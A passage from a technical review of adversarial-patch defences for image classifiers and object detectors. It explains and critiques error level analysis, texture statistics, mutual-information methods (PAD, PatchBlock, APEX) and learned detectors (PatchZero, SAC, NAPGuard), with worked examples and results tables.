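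Repeated saving has a similar effect on the whole map. According to IPLab, a camera original should produce a lot of white all over, almost like noise, because many of its fine details can still be lost. Each further save darkens the map, until saving no longer degrades the picture and the map is black. ELA therefore works best when the background has already lost its fine detail and the patch has not. In the map of a camera original, the background may be as bright as the patch.

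### Texture statistics from pairs of pixels

The other Fraunhofer detector uses a grey-level co-occurrence matrix (GLCM), a table of how often each pair of grey levels occurs at a fixed offset, such as one pixel to the right. The cell in row i and column j counts the pixels in the window that have grey level i and whose neighbour at that offset has level j. Dividing every cell by the total number of pairs gives p(i, j), the share of pairs with those levels.

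Haralick features are numbers computed from this table. They are named after Robert Haralick, who proposed a set of 14 with two colleagues in 1973. Two of the simplest are

contrast = Σ (i − j)² p(i, j)

energy = Σ p(i, j)²

where the sums run over all cells. Contrast is large when neighbours differ strongly. Energy is large when a few kinds of pair dominate, and equals 1 when the window contains only one kind. (Some programs take the square root and call that energy instead.)

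A 4 by 4 pixel window has three horizontal pairs in each row, or 12 in total. With two grey levels, dark = 0 and light = 1, the table of pairs has four cells. The next table gives their values for a flat dark window, a checkerboard, and a window with a dark left half and a light right half. The last column gives the ordinary entropy of the pixel values.

| Window | Dark, dark | Dark, light | Light, dark | Light, light | Contrast | Energy | Entropy |
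|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Checkerboard | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Left dark, right light | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 bit |

The checkerboard and the half-and-half window each contain eight dark and eight light pixels, so their entropy is the same. The GLCM separates them because every pair of neighbouring pixels differs in the checkerboard, but only one pair in three differs in the half-and-half window. Correlation, another Haralick feature, separates them even more clearly, since it is −1 for the checkerboard, where each pixel is the opposite of the one before it, and 0.5 for the half-and-half window.

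Contrast at a horizontal offset of one pixel is the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels, so it measures nearly the same thing as the gradients in LGS. Energy and correlation add more information because they depend on which pairs of pixel values occur and how regularly. A brick wall and a patch of random noise can have the same contrast, but the wall has higher energy because it repeats a small number of pairs.

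The results also depend on the number of grey levels, the offset and the direction. With 256 grey levels the table has 65,536 cells, but a window of 15 by 15 pixels provides only 210 horizontal pairs, so nearly every cell would be empty. Merging the levels first is common, and using 8 levels shrinks the table to 64 cells. But each merged level then spans 32 of the original ones, and a faint pattern can vanish inside a single level. If the defender compares each pixel of the checkerboard with the one two places to its right, every pair matches and the contrast falls from 1 to 0. Vertical stripes have high contrast horizontally but none vertically, so programs often average over several directions.

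To build a score map, a detector slides the window over the image and records the features at each position. With 8 grey levels, all 64 pairs of levels are equally likely in a patch of pure noise, so the energy is 1/64, or 0.016, and the contrast is 10.5. In a patch made of large smooth areas in all 8 levels, nearly all pairs match, so the energy is about 0.125 and the contrast is close to 0. Sky, skin and painted walls have values similar to those of the smooth patch. A texture detector should therefore detect noisy patches well but smooth ones poorly, unless the smooth patch is on a background with an obviously different texture.

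### Finding the outline with Chan-Vese segmentation

A score map from either detector is uneven. Parts of the patch may score low and parts of the background high, so a fixed threshold tends to produce holes and specks. The Fraunhofer team instead applied a segmentation based on the method of Tony Chan and Luminita Vese, which looks for a closed outline C that divides the map into two fairly uniform regions. In its standard form it minimises the energy

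E = μ · Length(C) + ν · Area(inside C) + λ₁ Σ_inside (u − c₁)² + λ₂ Σ_outside (u − c₂)²

(This energy is the quantity being minimised, not the Haralick feature of the same name.) u is the score at each location, c₁ the average score inside the outline, and c₂ the average outside. The two sums penalise scores that differ from the average of their own region, so the outline moves until high scores are on one side and low scores on the other. The length term penalises long and ragged outlines, which discourages specks. The area term penalises large regions, and many users set its weight ν to zero.

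A small example shows the effect of the length term. In a map of 10 by 10 cells, each cell in a 4 by 4 block scores 9, one isolated cell also scores 9, and the other 83 cells score 1. With μ = 20, ν = 0 and both λ = 1, the total without any outline is 903, the sum of the squared differences from the overall average. An outline around the block has a length of 16, which adds 320, and the isolated cell left outside adds 63, for a total of 383. Outlining the isolated cell as well removes the 63 but adds four sides at 20 each, for a total of 400. The lowest total therefore comes from outlining only the block. With μ = 10, it comes from outlining both.

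The program starts from an initial guess at the outline, computes the two averages, shifts the boundary to lower the energy, and repeats until nothing changes. The method doesn't need a sharp edge in the score map because it uses the averages of whole regions. This suits ELA and texture maps, where a JPEG block or a sliding window blurs the border of the patch.

JPEG blocks also limit the precision of the outline. A rounding error in one coefficient spreads over all 64 pixels of its block, so an entire block can appear bright even if it contains only a strip of the patch. A square patch 50 pixels wide touches seven or eight blocks in each direction. If the outline includes all of them, it measures 56 or 64 pixels across, and its IoU with the true patch is 0.80 or 0.61. Masking this area covers the whole patch but also removes some of the background around it.

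Clean images are a bigger problem for this method, because Chan-Vese divides a map into two regions whether or not there is a patch. In a photograph of a hedge under a clear sky, it may well outline the hedge. The method therefore needs another rule to decide when to raise an alarm, for example one based on the size and shape of the region or on the gap between c₁ and c₂.

### How accurate the two detectors were

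The team tested textured digital patches using subsets of ImageNet and ImageNet-Patch, smooth digital patches using a subset of LFW portraits with the adversarial stickers of Wei and colleagues, and printed patches using APRICOT and COCO photographs. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Kind of patch | Data | ELA | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured, digital | ImageNet and ImageNet-Patch | 93 | 86 |
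| Smooth, digital | LFW with stickers | 86 | 67 |
| Printed and photographed | APRICOT and COCO | 80 | 81 |

The datasets for the first two ELA figures are inferred. *Signals Are All You Need* gives the texture results for the two digital settings "respectively", in the order of the datasets, but summarises the ELA results as "between 93% and 86%", which is most naturally read in the same order.

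The texture detector's 19-point drop on stickers is expected, because stickers with large areas of even colour produce the same kinds of co-occurring pixel pairs as much of an ordinary portrait. If the ELA figures are in the right rows, ELA lost only 7 points between the same two test sets. That suggests ELA was using something besides texture, most likely compression history, since a smooth sticker pasted into an old JPEG differs from the rest of the image in compression history as much as a noisy one does. This is probably the best argument for ELA over measures of busyness, but the two test sets differ in more than the smoothness of the patches.

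Whether these accuracies are good depends on the proportion of patched images in each test. If half of the images contained a patch, guessing would give 50%, and 67% would be a weak result. The same 67% could come from a detector that found 67% of the patches and raised a false alarm on 33% of the clean images, or from one that found only 34% of the patches and raised no false alarms.

The variety of patches also matters. A test on thousands of ImageNet-Patch images covers at most ten patch patterns, so anyone who tunes the detector on some of these images has already seen many of the patterns in the test.

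The difference of one percentage point on the photographed patches is too small to establish the slight advantage the team sees for the texture detector. Even if the test used 2,000 images, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so another selection of photographs could easily reverse the order.

Pairing APRICOT with COCO is a particular problem for ELA, which could partly separate the two collections by their compression alone. An easy control would be to crop the patches out of the APRICOT photographs and count how many of the remaining images the detector still flags. Texture statistics are less prone to this problem, but sharpening and noise reduction in phones also change them.

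The 80% also isn't comparable to the IoU of over 88% that Bunzel and colleagues reported for their edge-based detector on APRICOT, because IoU measures only how well the detected outline fits the patch.

An accuracy of 80% would be too low for an unattended alarm. Suppose the detector is equally accurate on patched and clean images, so it finds 80% of patches and wrongly flags 20% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 contains a patch, then out of 1,000 images the detector would flag about 200 clean ones and have an 80% chance of flagging the patched one. About one alarm in 250 would be correct. A system that repairs the flagged region and continues running can tolerate many more false alarms, provided the repair does little damage.

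Combining the two measures may improve detection somewhat. Xiang and Acuna argue that a detector relying on a single residual (their word for a map, like ELA's, with most of the picture content removed) misses some manipulations and is easier to evade. Their method feeds ELA and several noise measurements into one trained classifier, whereas the Fraunhofer detectors each use one kind of evidence. Combining the Fraunhofer detectors would help only if they make mistakes on different images, and their similar totals on APRICOT don't show whether they do.

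### Inpainting or a plain block

Once there is an outline, the Fraunhofer pipeline removes the patch by inpainting, for which the team proposed two kinds of technique.

Inpainting based on signal processing calculates missing pixels from the pixels around them. One simple version repeatedly replaces each missing pixel with the average of its neighbours until the values stop changing. If a row has two missing pixels between pixels with values of 100 and 160, they settle at 120 and 140. The result is smooth and usually blurry, but predictable and free of new objects.

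Diffusion models are trained on large collections of images to remove noise step by step. For inpainting, the model fills the hole with random noise and gradually turns it into content that fits the surroundings. Unlike averaging, it can continue a brick pattern or the edge of a table. It can also invent an object, which the victim model may then detect, so that a new error replaces the old one.

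Repairing the image with an inpainting program might also create a new vulnerability. *Markpainting* (2021) describes small changes to an image that force many inpainting programs to fill a hole with content of the attacker's choice. In one example, the program paints the Mona Lisa into an empty part of a cartoon. An attacker with access to the file could try similar changes to the pixels around a patch, so that removing the patch produces a harmful picture. Someone who only puts up a printed sticker has much less control over those pixels.

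A plain block avoids both problems. Bunzel and Gelbing (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Robustness against Occlusion*, found that it is enough to neutralise a detected patch. They tried blocks of different sizes and colours on APRICOT and on COCO images attacked with Robust DPatch, a method aimed at object detectors. The earlier *PatchZero* (2023) paints over the detected region with the mean pixel value, and reports strong results on image classification, object detection and video.

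It makes sense that so crude a repair works, because the patch has to be removed but the area that replaces it doesn't have to look realistic. The benefit depends on what the patch covers, though. APRICOT's patches cause false detections, so a block over one of them hides little useful information. The repair helps less when a person holds the patch in front of their body. The random-noise patch of Thys and colleagues hid some people just by covering part of them, and a grey block would probably do about the same. Inpainting could recover those people only by guessing what they look like behind the patch.

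Where a block is good enough, the pipeline also doesn't need a trained network at the end. It then consists only of formulas and the settings people have chosen for them, such as the JPEG quality, the number of grey levels and the weight μ.

### From patches to noise and deepfakes

The group has since extended the approach to other attacks. In *Statistical Feature-Based Detection of Adversarial Noise and Patch Attacks*, Bunzel, Frick and colleagues (2026) begin with noise attacks, which change every pixel slightly, and test mainly on ImageNet classification. They look for statistical features that reveal such changes across a range of attacks, and present these features as a lightweight, interpretable part of a larger detector that distinguishes several kinds of attack.

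A patch differs from the rest of its image, so a detector can find it by comparing regions of the same image. When an attack has altered every pixel, no untouched region remains, and the defender has to compare the image with what is normal for clean images in general. A detector that relies on this second comparison depends more heavily on calibration data and may need new data when the cameras or the compression change.

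The chapter also covers patches that attack deepfake detectors, which decide whether an image is genuine or generated. An attacker adds a patch to a fake image so that the deepfake detector accepts it as real. Bunzel and colleagues combine statistical and spatial features to find the traces that the patch leaves.

A face swap is itself a pasted region and can have its own compression history, so ELA might flag the new face as well as the patch. In ordinary object detection, flagging the face would be a false alarm. In this setting it is an advantage, because either finding is a reason to distrust the image, and the operator may not need to know which of the two caused it. Fully generated images are harder because the background has no earlier compression history for a patch to differ from.

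## The view that patches do not match their surroundings

Foliage is a problem for gradient and entropy measures because they depend only on a region's own content. Comparing each region with its neighbours might avoid this. A region full of leaves is busy, but so are the regions around it, and they all show the same hedge. If a patch is taped to the hedge, its content is unrelated to the leaves around it.

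In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) expect two kinds of mismatch between a patch and its surroundings, because an attacker makes the patch separately and adds it to the scene or the file afterwards. The first is semantic independence, which means that the surroundings give no information about the content of the patch. The second is spatial heterogeneity, which means that the patch may differ in image quality because it went through a different camera, generation process or compression.

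Neither mismatch requires the patch to be noisy. A patch that shows a dog can have ordinary gradients and entropy but still be unrelated to the jacket it covers. The mismatch should also be harder for an attacker to remove than noise. An attacker can smooth a patch by adding one penalty during optimisation, but to match the surroundings they must know what those will be. A reusable patch has to work in places the attacker has never seen.

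Many harmless things are also created separately from their surroundings, which weakens the argument. A poster on a wall or a print on a T-shirt is as unrelated to its surroundings as a patch is. A difference in image quality is more specific to patches, at least in an unedited photograph, but captions, logos and collages produce it too.

### Mutual information

Jing and colleagues measure how closely two windows are related by their mutual information, the number of bits that the pixel values of one window give about those of the other:

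I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

H(A) and H(B) are the entropies of the two windows, and H(A, B) is the entropy of the pairs of pixels at the same position in both windows. If the windows are unrelated, the pairs are as varied as they can be, and H(A, B) equals H(A) + H(B), so the difference is zero. If one window determines the other, the pairs are only as varied as the window that determines the other.

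Suppose window A has four pixels: dark, dark, light, light. The table compares it with four possible neighbours.

| Neighbour B | H(A) | H(B) | H(A, B) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, dark, light, light | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Light, light, dark, dark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Dark, light, dark, light | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 bits |
| Dark, dark, dark, dark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

The second neighbour is the negative of A but still shares a full bit with it, because mutual information measures how well one window predicts the other, not how similar they look. The third has the same entropy as the first two, but knowing a pixel of A doesn't help predict the corresponding pixel of B, so it scores 0. The flat window in the last row also scores 0, because it has no variation to predict. Two neighbouring windows of the same white wall therefore share 0 bits, just as two unrelated windows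 do, which causes problems later.

### How PAD works

PAD computes one score map for content and another for image quality. For the content map, it slides a window over the image and scores each position by the average mutual information between that window and the same-sized windows above, below, left and right of it. Windows at the edge of the image have only two or three neighbours.

The quality map uses recompression, as ELA does. PAD saves the image again at several JPEG qualities and squares the change at each pixel, averaging over the c colour channels:

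D(x, y, Q_r) = (1/c) Σ [ f(x, y, i) − f_Qr(x, y, i) ]²

Here f is the image before saving and f_Qr is the image after saving at quality Q_r. By trying several qualities, the defender avoids having to guess the background's quality. But the resulting maps can contradict each other, because the patch looks dark when Q_r is close to the patch's own quality, and Jing and colleagues do not state how they combine the maps.

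PAD smooths the quality map, rescales both maps to run from 0 to 255, and adds them with equal weight:

H_fuse = 0.5 · H_mi + 0.5 · H_cd

It then sets everything below the 80th percentile of the combined map to zero. This threshold adapts to each image, but it keeps about a fifth of every image, whether or not there is a patch. If the patch covers 5% of the image, at least three quarters of what remains is background.

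PAD uses morphological operations, which change regions according to their shape, to remove this background. An opening shrinks every region and then grows it back, so anything narrower than a chosen width disappears. A closing grows regions first and then shrinks them, which fills small holes. PAD applies an opening, a closing and a second, stronger opening. The supplement to *PAD* (2024) bases their widths on the shorter side of the image. For a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, these are 12, 6 and 18 pixels. A patch on a distant pedestrian may be narrower than 18 pixels, in which case the last opening deletes it.

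The surviving regions have rough outlines, so PAD refines them by dividing the image into segments with SAM, the pretrained model that APEX also uses, and selecting every segment that lies more than half inside those regions. This rule suits a patch on a shirt because the patch lies almost entirely inside the surviving regions, so PAD selects it, while most of the person lies outside them and stays visible.

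Finally, PAD paints the selected segments black. Jing and colleagues also tried the inpainting method that Jedi uses, but black scored higher in 38 of 45 comparisons. This fits Bunzel and Gelbing's finding that a plain block is enough.

PAD does not train on patches or modify the victim model, but it depends on SAM, so it does not meet the strictest sense of "without retraining".

### Whether a patch has high or low mutual information

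If a patch is independent of its surroundings, it should share little information with them, so low mutual information should suggest a patch. But PAD's published equations use the average mutual information as the score without inverting it, add it to the quality map, and delete everything below the threshold. Taken literally, they keep the windows most closely related to their neighbours.

The supplement describes the map as an "independence heatmap" on which a cluttered background scores low because adjacent regions are related. That would require an inversion, but none of the equations contains one. Jing also released code for PAD, but its README only explains how to install and run it, so anyone who wants to reuse the method should check the sign in the script. The map does seem to work in practice, since the content map alone raised detection scores for all five patches in one of the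 paper's tests.

Two later defences have the same problem. Wang and colleagues write that mutual information decreases drastically at a patch, but APEX's equations also keep high values. In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) report that regions with a patch have "abnormally high" mutual information, the opposite of what PAD's argument predicts.

The way a program estimates mutual information could explain this. Suppose two windows of 16 by 16 pixels each contain all 256 grey levels once, in unrelated random orders. Each window has an entropy of 8 bits. The 256 pairs of corresponding pixels are all different, so the pairs also have an entropy of 8 bits. The formula then gives 8 + 8 − 8 = 8 bits, the highest possible value, as if one window determined the other. The windows are unrelated, but 256 pixels are too few to show this when there are 65,536 possible pairs.

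Larger windows reduce the error but do not remove it. Two 50 by 50 pixel windows of unrelated, uniform noise would still appear to share about 4.6 bits of information, while a plain wall with a few grey levels would score near 0. So with many grey levels and small windows, the estimate largely follows entropy. High values would mark a noisy patch because it is busy, not because it fails to match its surroundings.

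Wang and colleagues use all 256 levels, so this could well apply to APEX. Whether it applies to PAD is less clear, because merging the levels first would nearly remove the error (with 8 levels, the same two windows of noise would share about 0.01 bits). PAD's supplement also shows shelves full of goods, where entropy is high across much of the background but PAD's content map stays fairly stable. That would be surprising if the map measured only entropy.

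Inverting the map would not fully solve the problem, because skies and bare walls have the lowest mutual information. Wang and colleagues recognise that flat regions can score low without a patch. They multiply each score by 1 + 0.5 · H, where H is the local entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This raises the scores of busy regions, which helps only if high scores are treated as suspicious.

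To measure mismatch, a defender could shuffle the pixels of one window, recalculate the mutual information, and subtract the result from the original value, because any mutual information left after shuffling is estimation error. Flat regions would still need separate treatment.

### PAD's results on digital patches

Jing and colleagues tested PAD on the test images of INRIA Person with eleven digital patches. Two were squares of noise in the upper left corner, three came from the method of Thys and colleagues, and six were natural-looking. They kept PAD's settings the same throughout. They compared PAD with methods including LGS, Jedi and SAC. SAC is a learned detector trained on patches that resembled noise.

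The table gives the mean average precision (mAP, the AP averaged over object classes) of the detector Faster R-CNN, in per cent. The figures for the three groups of patches are averages calculated from the published results.

| Defence | No patch | Noise | Thys and colleagues' method | Natural-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 28.2 | 55.9 | 65.2 |
| LGS | 96.0 | 96.0 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
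| SAC | 96.1 | 96.2 | 82.7 | 66.4 |
| Jedi | 96.0 | 94.2 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| PAD | 96.1 | 96.3 | 87.1 | 83.5 |

Every defence worked against the noise squares, which sit in a corner and rarely cover a person. The natural-looking patches are the important test, because if PAD's argument is right, PAD should keep working when busyness fails to reveal a patch. On these patches, PAD raised mAP by 18 points, LGS by 5, and the others by less than 5.

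On the smaller detector YOLOv5s, PAD again did best on natural-looking patches, with an average mAP of 62.9% against 50.0% for Jedi. But the patches had lowered mAP from 95.7% to 34.8%, so PAD recovered less than half of the loss.

Jing and colleagues also measured how often each defence found the patch. They left out LGS because it doesn't mark continuous regions. These figures are again average percentages for Faster R-CNN.

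| Patches | SAC | Jedi | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100 | 25.0 | 100 |
| Thys and colleagues' method | 35.8 | 32.5 | 78.9 |
| Natural-looking | 5.6 | 33.1 | 65.9 |

A learned detector can perform much worse on patches unlike those in its training data, as SAC's drop from 100% to 5.6% shows. PAD also did poorly on one natural-looking patch, which it found only 31% of the time, compared with 67% to 81% for the other five patches.

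This measure counts a patch as found if the mask covers at least half of it, with no penalty for covering too much. Blacking out the whole image would therefore score 100%. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that excessive masking would lower mAP. That is true if the mask covers people, but not if it covers only background. In the later paper *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues argue that patch removal defences overlook false positives and that existing evaluations are inadequate.

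The measure can also understate how well a defence works. Jedi found only 9% of the smaller noise squares by this measure, but it raised mAP from 52.5% to 94.2%, so it evidently disabled many patches while covering less than half of each.

The supplement includes results for T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors. On images from INRIA, the main test set for PAD, PAD raised the mAP of YOLOv2 from 17.1% to 74.9%, compared with 40.2% for Jedi. On COCO photographs of people, PAD raised mAP only from 10.6% to 30.9%. This was still the highest score among the defenses compared, but most of the damage from the attack remained.

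All of these figures come from the 2024 paper that introduced PAD. The paper adjusted Jedi's settings for some patches because the defaults worked poorly, and other researchers might have adjusted them differently.

### PatchBlock

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed PatchBlock for devices with little computing power, such as those in surveillance cameras and vehicles. It runs on the device's CPU while the model it protects runs on the GPU.

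PatchBlock moves a window of 50 by 50 pixels across the image and calculates the mutual information between each window and its neighbours. An earlier approach compared each window with the whole image. Switching to neighbours cut the calculation time from about 250 to 60 milliseconds per image on a laptop.

An isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that split the data at thresholds until each item is on its own, then looks for unusual windows. Unusual items take fewer splits to isolate. If four windows have values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 bits and a fifth has 4.6, a random threshold between the lowest and highest value has a 92% chance of isolating the fifth. PatchBlock saves time by searching for thresholds that separate two groups well instead of using random thresholds.

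The forest treats unusually high and unusually low values alike, so PatchBlock avoids the question of sign. It does need the patch to be rare, and a patch that fills much of the image might stop looking unusual. (The printed algorithm passes the windows themselves to the forest, without showing where mutual information comes in.)

PatchBlock repairs the most unusual windows with singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a window as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. It keeps the strongest patterns until they account for 85% to 90% of the information, and drops the rest. Vertical stripes need only one pattern and come back unchanged, while noise is spread over dozens and loses detail. Because PatchBlock selects a fixed share of the windows, it alters part of every image, including clean ones. When it selects a window that contains no patch, this repair should do much less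 harm than blacking the window out.

PatchBlock has no pretrained components and fits the forest to each image from scratch, without labels or examples of patches. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used experiments to choose the window size, the outlier threshold and the amount of information to keep, but PatchBlock still comes closer than PAD or APEX to the strictest sense of "without retraining".

They tested classification on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. The table gives the percentage accuracies on the laptop for patches of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced and for LaVAN. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than the other two.

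| Model | No attack | Brown and colleagues' patch | After PatchBlock | LaVAN | After PatchBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 75.4 | 0.5 | 62.1 | 0 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5 | 3.0 | 68.7 | 6.0 | 72.3 |
| ViT | 83.9 | 0 | 77.9 | 5.8 | 73.1 |

These are large recoveries for such a simple method. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as minimal, but they do not separately report accuracy for clean images that have passed through PatchBlock.

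Some of the numbers also look odd. ViT's accuracy after a LaVAN attack is about 73% on two of the devices and 83.2% on the third. The same program should give nearly the same result on every device, and the variation of about 1% that Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute to random sampling is too small to explain the 10-point gap.

The person-detection test of PatchBlock used the patch of Thys and colleagues against YOLOv4. PatchBlock raised the score from 14.28% to 92.86% on INRIA and from 17.07% to 100% on CASIA, and the figures were identical on all three devices. The INRIA scores are almost exactly 2/14 and 13/14, which suggests a very small test. These results are much weaker evidence than the ones on ImageNet.

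In a comparison on ResNet-50, PatchBlock scored 68.65%, well above the 53.86% listed for LGS. Its lead over two earlier defences from the same group, which scored 67.10% and 66.2%, is too small to mean much with 1,000 images.

PatchBlock's clearer advantage is speed. It took 0.07 seconds per ImageNet image on the laptop and 0.32 seconds on the weakest device, while Jedi took 1.13 seconds in the same paper's comparison. The larger images used for person detection took 0.3 to 1.4 seconds. PatchBlock takes two to six times as long as the classifier it protects, so running the two in parallel avoids a delay only if the CPU can process several images at once.

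### APEX and small patches

Wang and colleagues address a problem they call signal dilution. When a method scores a whole image at once, the background can drown out the unusual features of a patch. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels makes up 0.3% of a 640 by 480 photograph, so it barely affects the image's overall statistics. The same patch makes up 5% of a 100 by 200 pixel crop around the person wearing it.

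APEX therefore first finds candidate boxes by running the victim detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5 or so. The reasoning is that a hiding attack pushes a person's confidence below the normal threshold but rarely close to zero, and that the patch is usually on or near the person. APEX then merges overlapping boxes, crops the image to each one, and analyses the crops separately.

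APEX computes two maps within a crop. For the first, it blurs the image and calculates the mutual information between neighbouring windows, weighted by entropy as described above. Blurring weakens fine natural texture, but a patch's colour blocks and strong contrasts tend to remain. The second map marks where the direction or strength of the gradients changes abruptly, at three image scales. It is meant to catch the border of a patch whose colours resemble the background.

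APEX averages the two maps, keeps the top 15%, and selects the SAM segments that lie more than 70% inside the result. It enlarges the selected area slightly and inpaints it with LaMa.

Wang and colleagues chose four of these settings by trying 625 combinations and comparing how well each located patches. This comparison requires images where the patch locations are known, so examples of patches influenced APEX even though no network trained on them.

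The tests used INRIA, COCO and a set of thermal images, with eight kinds of digital patch and five object detectors. APEX had the highest mAP in 37 of the 40 combinations. The next table gives the percentage of patches that each defence located with an IoU above 0.5. This standard is stricter than the one in PAD's tests because a mask that is much too large also fails.

| Patch | SAC | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
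|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 37.8 | 48.2 | 68.9 | 82.4 |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 9.6 | 8.5 | 48.2 | 71.3 |
| LAP (natural-looking, irregular outline) | 1.4 | 5.7 | 40.0 | 62.3 |
| Bulb (for thermal cameras) | 19.5 | 27.4 | 50.6 | 70.7 |

PAD came second for all eight kinds of patch, and its lead over Jedi was largest on natural-looking patches. These results are useful support for PAD because they come from a competing team that had an interest in making APEX look better.

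When Wang and colleagues switched off the candidate boxes, the share of patches located fell from 82.4% to 75.7% for patches without a natural appearance, and from 67.8% to 62.7% for natural-looking ones. Signal dilution therefore seems to be real but moderate for patches of ordinary size. Removing the mutual information map had a much larger effect, lowering the same two figures to 61.9% and 53.6%. Without the border map, APEX found more patches, but its false positive rate for patches without a natural appearance rose from 5.6% to 24.0%.

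Wang and colleagues also report a clear lead on patches smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, on irregular patches, and on patches that blend into the background. For the last group, they chose patches and backgrounds with high entropy and many edges. Busy patches in busy scenes are a fair challenge, but two busy textures can still look quite different. A smooth patch on a smooth wall of similar colour would test the idea of mismatch more directly.

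APEX performed worse on paintings. On patched images from a collection of 1,529 artworks showing people, it located 78.4% of patches, with a false positive rate of 27.5%. Wang and colleagues explain that brushstrokes can resemble the texture of a patch, and that detectors trained on photographs often miss painted people, which leaves APEX without a candidate box.

Missing boxes are a risk in photographs too. At the threshold of 0.1, the detector found 96.8% of the people in INRIA but only 80.9% of those in COCO, so about one in five people in COCO had no box of their own. The boxes also cover only the kinds of object the operator wants to protect, so if those are people, an appearing attack elsewhere in the scene may never be analyzed.

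APEX is also slow. It needs 7 to 9 seconds to process each image on a high-end GPU, and finding the patches takes most of that time. Using eight such GPUs in parallel reduced the average to 1.2 seconds, which is still far too slow for live video.

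## The view that a detector must learn what patches look like

Searching through 625 combinations of settings for APEX was already a step towards training. A defender can go further and train a network to learn the whole scoring formula from examples of patches. One reason to do so is that fixed formulas are unreliable on smooth patches, foliage and bare walls. Nobody has found a formula that works for all patches, and attackers can design new patches that evade the existing formulas.

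Training can also combine cues that are too weak to use alone. If five cues are each right for 70% of regions and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right for about 84%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real cues are not independent (gradients and entropy often fail on the same foliage). A network can also learn cues that no designer would think of, such as a colour combination that optimisation tends to produce. If the training data include clean photographs, the network also learns from thousands of examples of leaves, lettering and brickwork labelled "harmless", which a fixed formula never does.

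A trained detector may learn to recognize only the patches in its training data. In PAD's tests, SAC's performance dropped sharply on natural-looking patches, which shows how severe this weakness can be. Much of the work on learned detectors tries to reduce it while keeping the benefits of training.

### Learning to outline a patch

The most direct approach is to train a segmentation network to label every pixel "patch" or "not patch". The training labels take almost no work to produce, because the defender pastes the patches into the images and knows exactly which pixels they cover.

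*PatchZero* uses a standard segmentation network, PSPNet, with weights pretrained on ImageNet. For each pixel, the network outputs the probability that the pixel is genuine. The main part of the training loss is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability the network gave to the correct label. For a patch pixel, an output of 10% gives a loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.11, while an output of 90% gives −ln 0.1, or 2.30, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. Half of the training images are clean, and false alarms on them also raise the loss.

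In use, PatchZero marks every pixel whose probability is below 0.5, then widens the mask by a few pixels because the network sometimes misses the border of the patch.

If the patch finder is itself a network, an attacker can optimise a patch to fool both it and the victim model. The one obstacle is the threshold, because a hard step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. Attackers get around this by running the system with the real threshold but computing gradients with a smooth S-shaped curve in its place.

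PatchZero's training includes such attacks, in two stages. In the first, the patches target only the victim model. The second stage starts once the patch finder has begun to work, and creates new patches against both networks at every training step. If training started with the second stage, the patch finder would learn little, because its gradients would be more or less random and so would not produce useful patches.

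SAC, the defence in *Segment and Complete* (2021), also trains a segmenter and strengthens it against attacks on itself. A further step, shape completion, is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the segmenter's mask is close enough to the true one in Hamming distance, the number of pixels on which two masks disagree.

Suppose the patch is a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and the segmenter misses 50 of its pixels and wrongly adds 30 outside it, so the predicted mask differs from the true square by 80 pixels. If the defender removes every square of this size that differs from the predicted mask by at most 500 pixels, the true square must be among them. Shifting a square sideways by two pixels changes 400 pixels, so the defender also removes a border about two pixels wide around the patch. This extra loss is small, but the guarantee does not help with a patch that the segmenter misses altogether.

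A trained segmenter can be very precise on images like those it was trained on. On clean aerial photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, PatchZero wrongly flagged about 5 pixels in a million, roughly one pixel in every three images. It is also fast, adding about 5 milliseconds per image when a classifier processed 50,000 ImageNet images on one GPU (12 minutes in total, compared with 8 without PatchZero).

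New patch shapes are not much of a problem, because the network classifies pixels, not outlines. PatchZero trained one version of its detector only on square patches and tested it on diamonds, octagons and rectangles. The attack lowered the object detector's mAP from 27.33% to 0, and the defense raised it back to 20.67%.

New attack methods are somewhat harder for PatchZero to handle. The team trained it on patches from one method at a time and tested it on three. When they trained it on masked PGD, which changes the patch in repeated small steps, the protected classifier labelled 81.1% of images correctly under the same attack but 71.7% under masked Carlini-Wagner. Training on Carlini-Wagner patches gave 77.4% on those and 80.7% on PGD patches. Carlini-Wagner patches are the weakest of the three kinds and the hardest to detect. The team's explanation is that a network that can find subtle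 patches will also find obvious ones.

However, none of the three methods is designed to make a patch look natural. In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues tested PatchZero on three sets of natural-looking patches without retraining it, and its AP was 0 on all of them. PatchZero can also miss a patch whose texture resembles the background. Such patches also defeat measures of mismatch.

### Learning to draw a box around a patch

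An object detector can also learn "patch" as one of its classes. The training images then need only a box around each patch instead of a label for every pixel.

Ad-YOLO adds a patch class to a person detector from the YOLO family, which still detects ordinary objects. The training data therefore need boxes around both patches and objects. Because one network detects both, finding patches takes hardly any extra time. However, this network replaces the victim model, so an operator who cannot change that model cannot use Ad-YOLO.

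NAPGuard is a separate YOLOv5 detector with "patch" as its only class. Detecting patches separately seems to work better than training one detector to find both patches and other objects. Wu and colleagues trained a version of Ad-YOLO with the same architecture on nearly the same data. It reached an average AP of 30.8% on natural-looking patches, while a plain detector that looked only for patches reached 52.1%. They suspect that learning many other classes keeps Ad-YOLO from learning the patterns of patches accurately.

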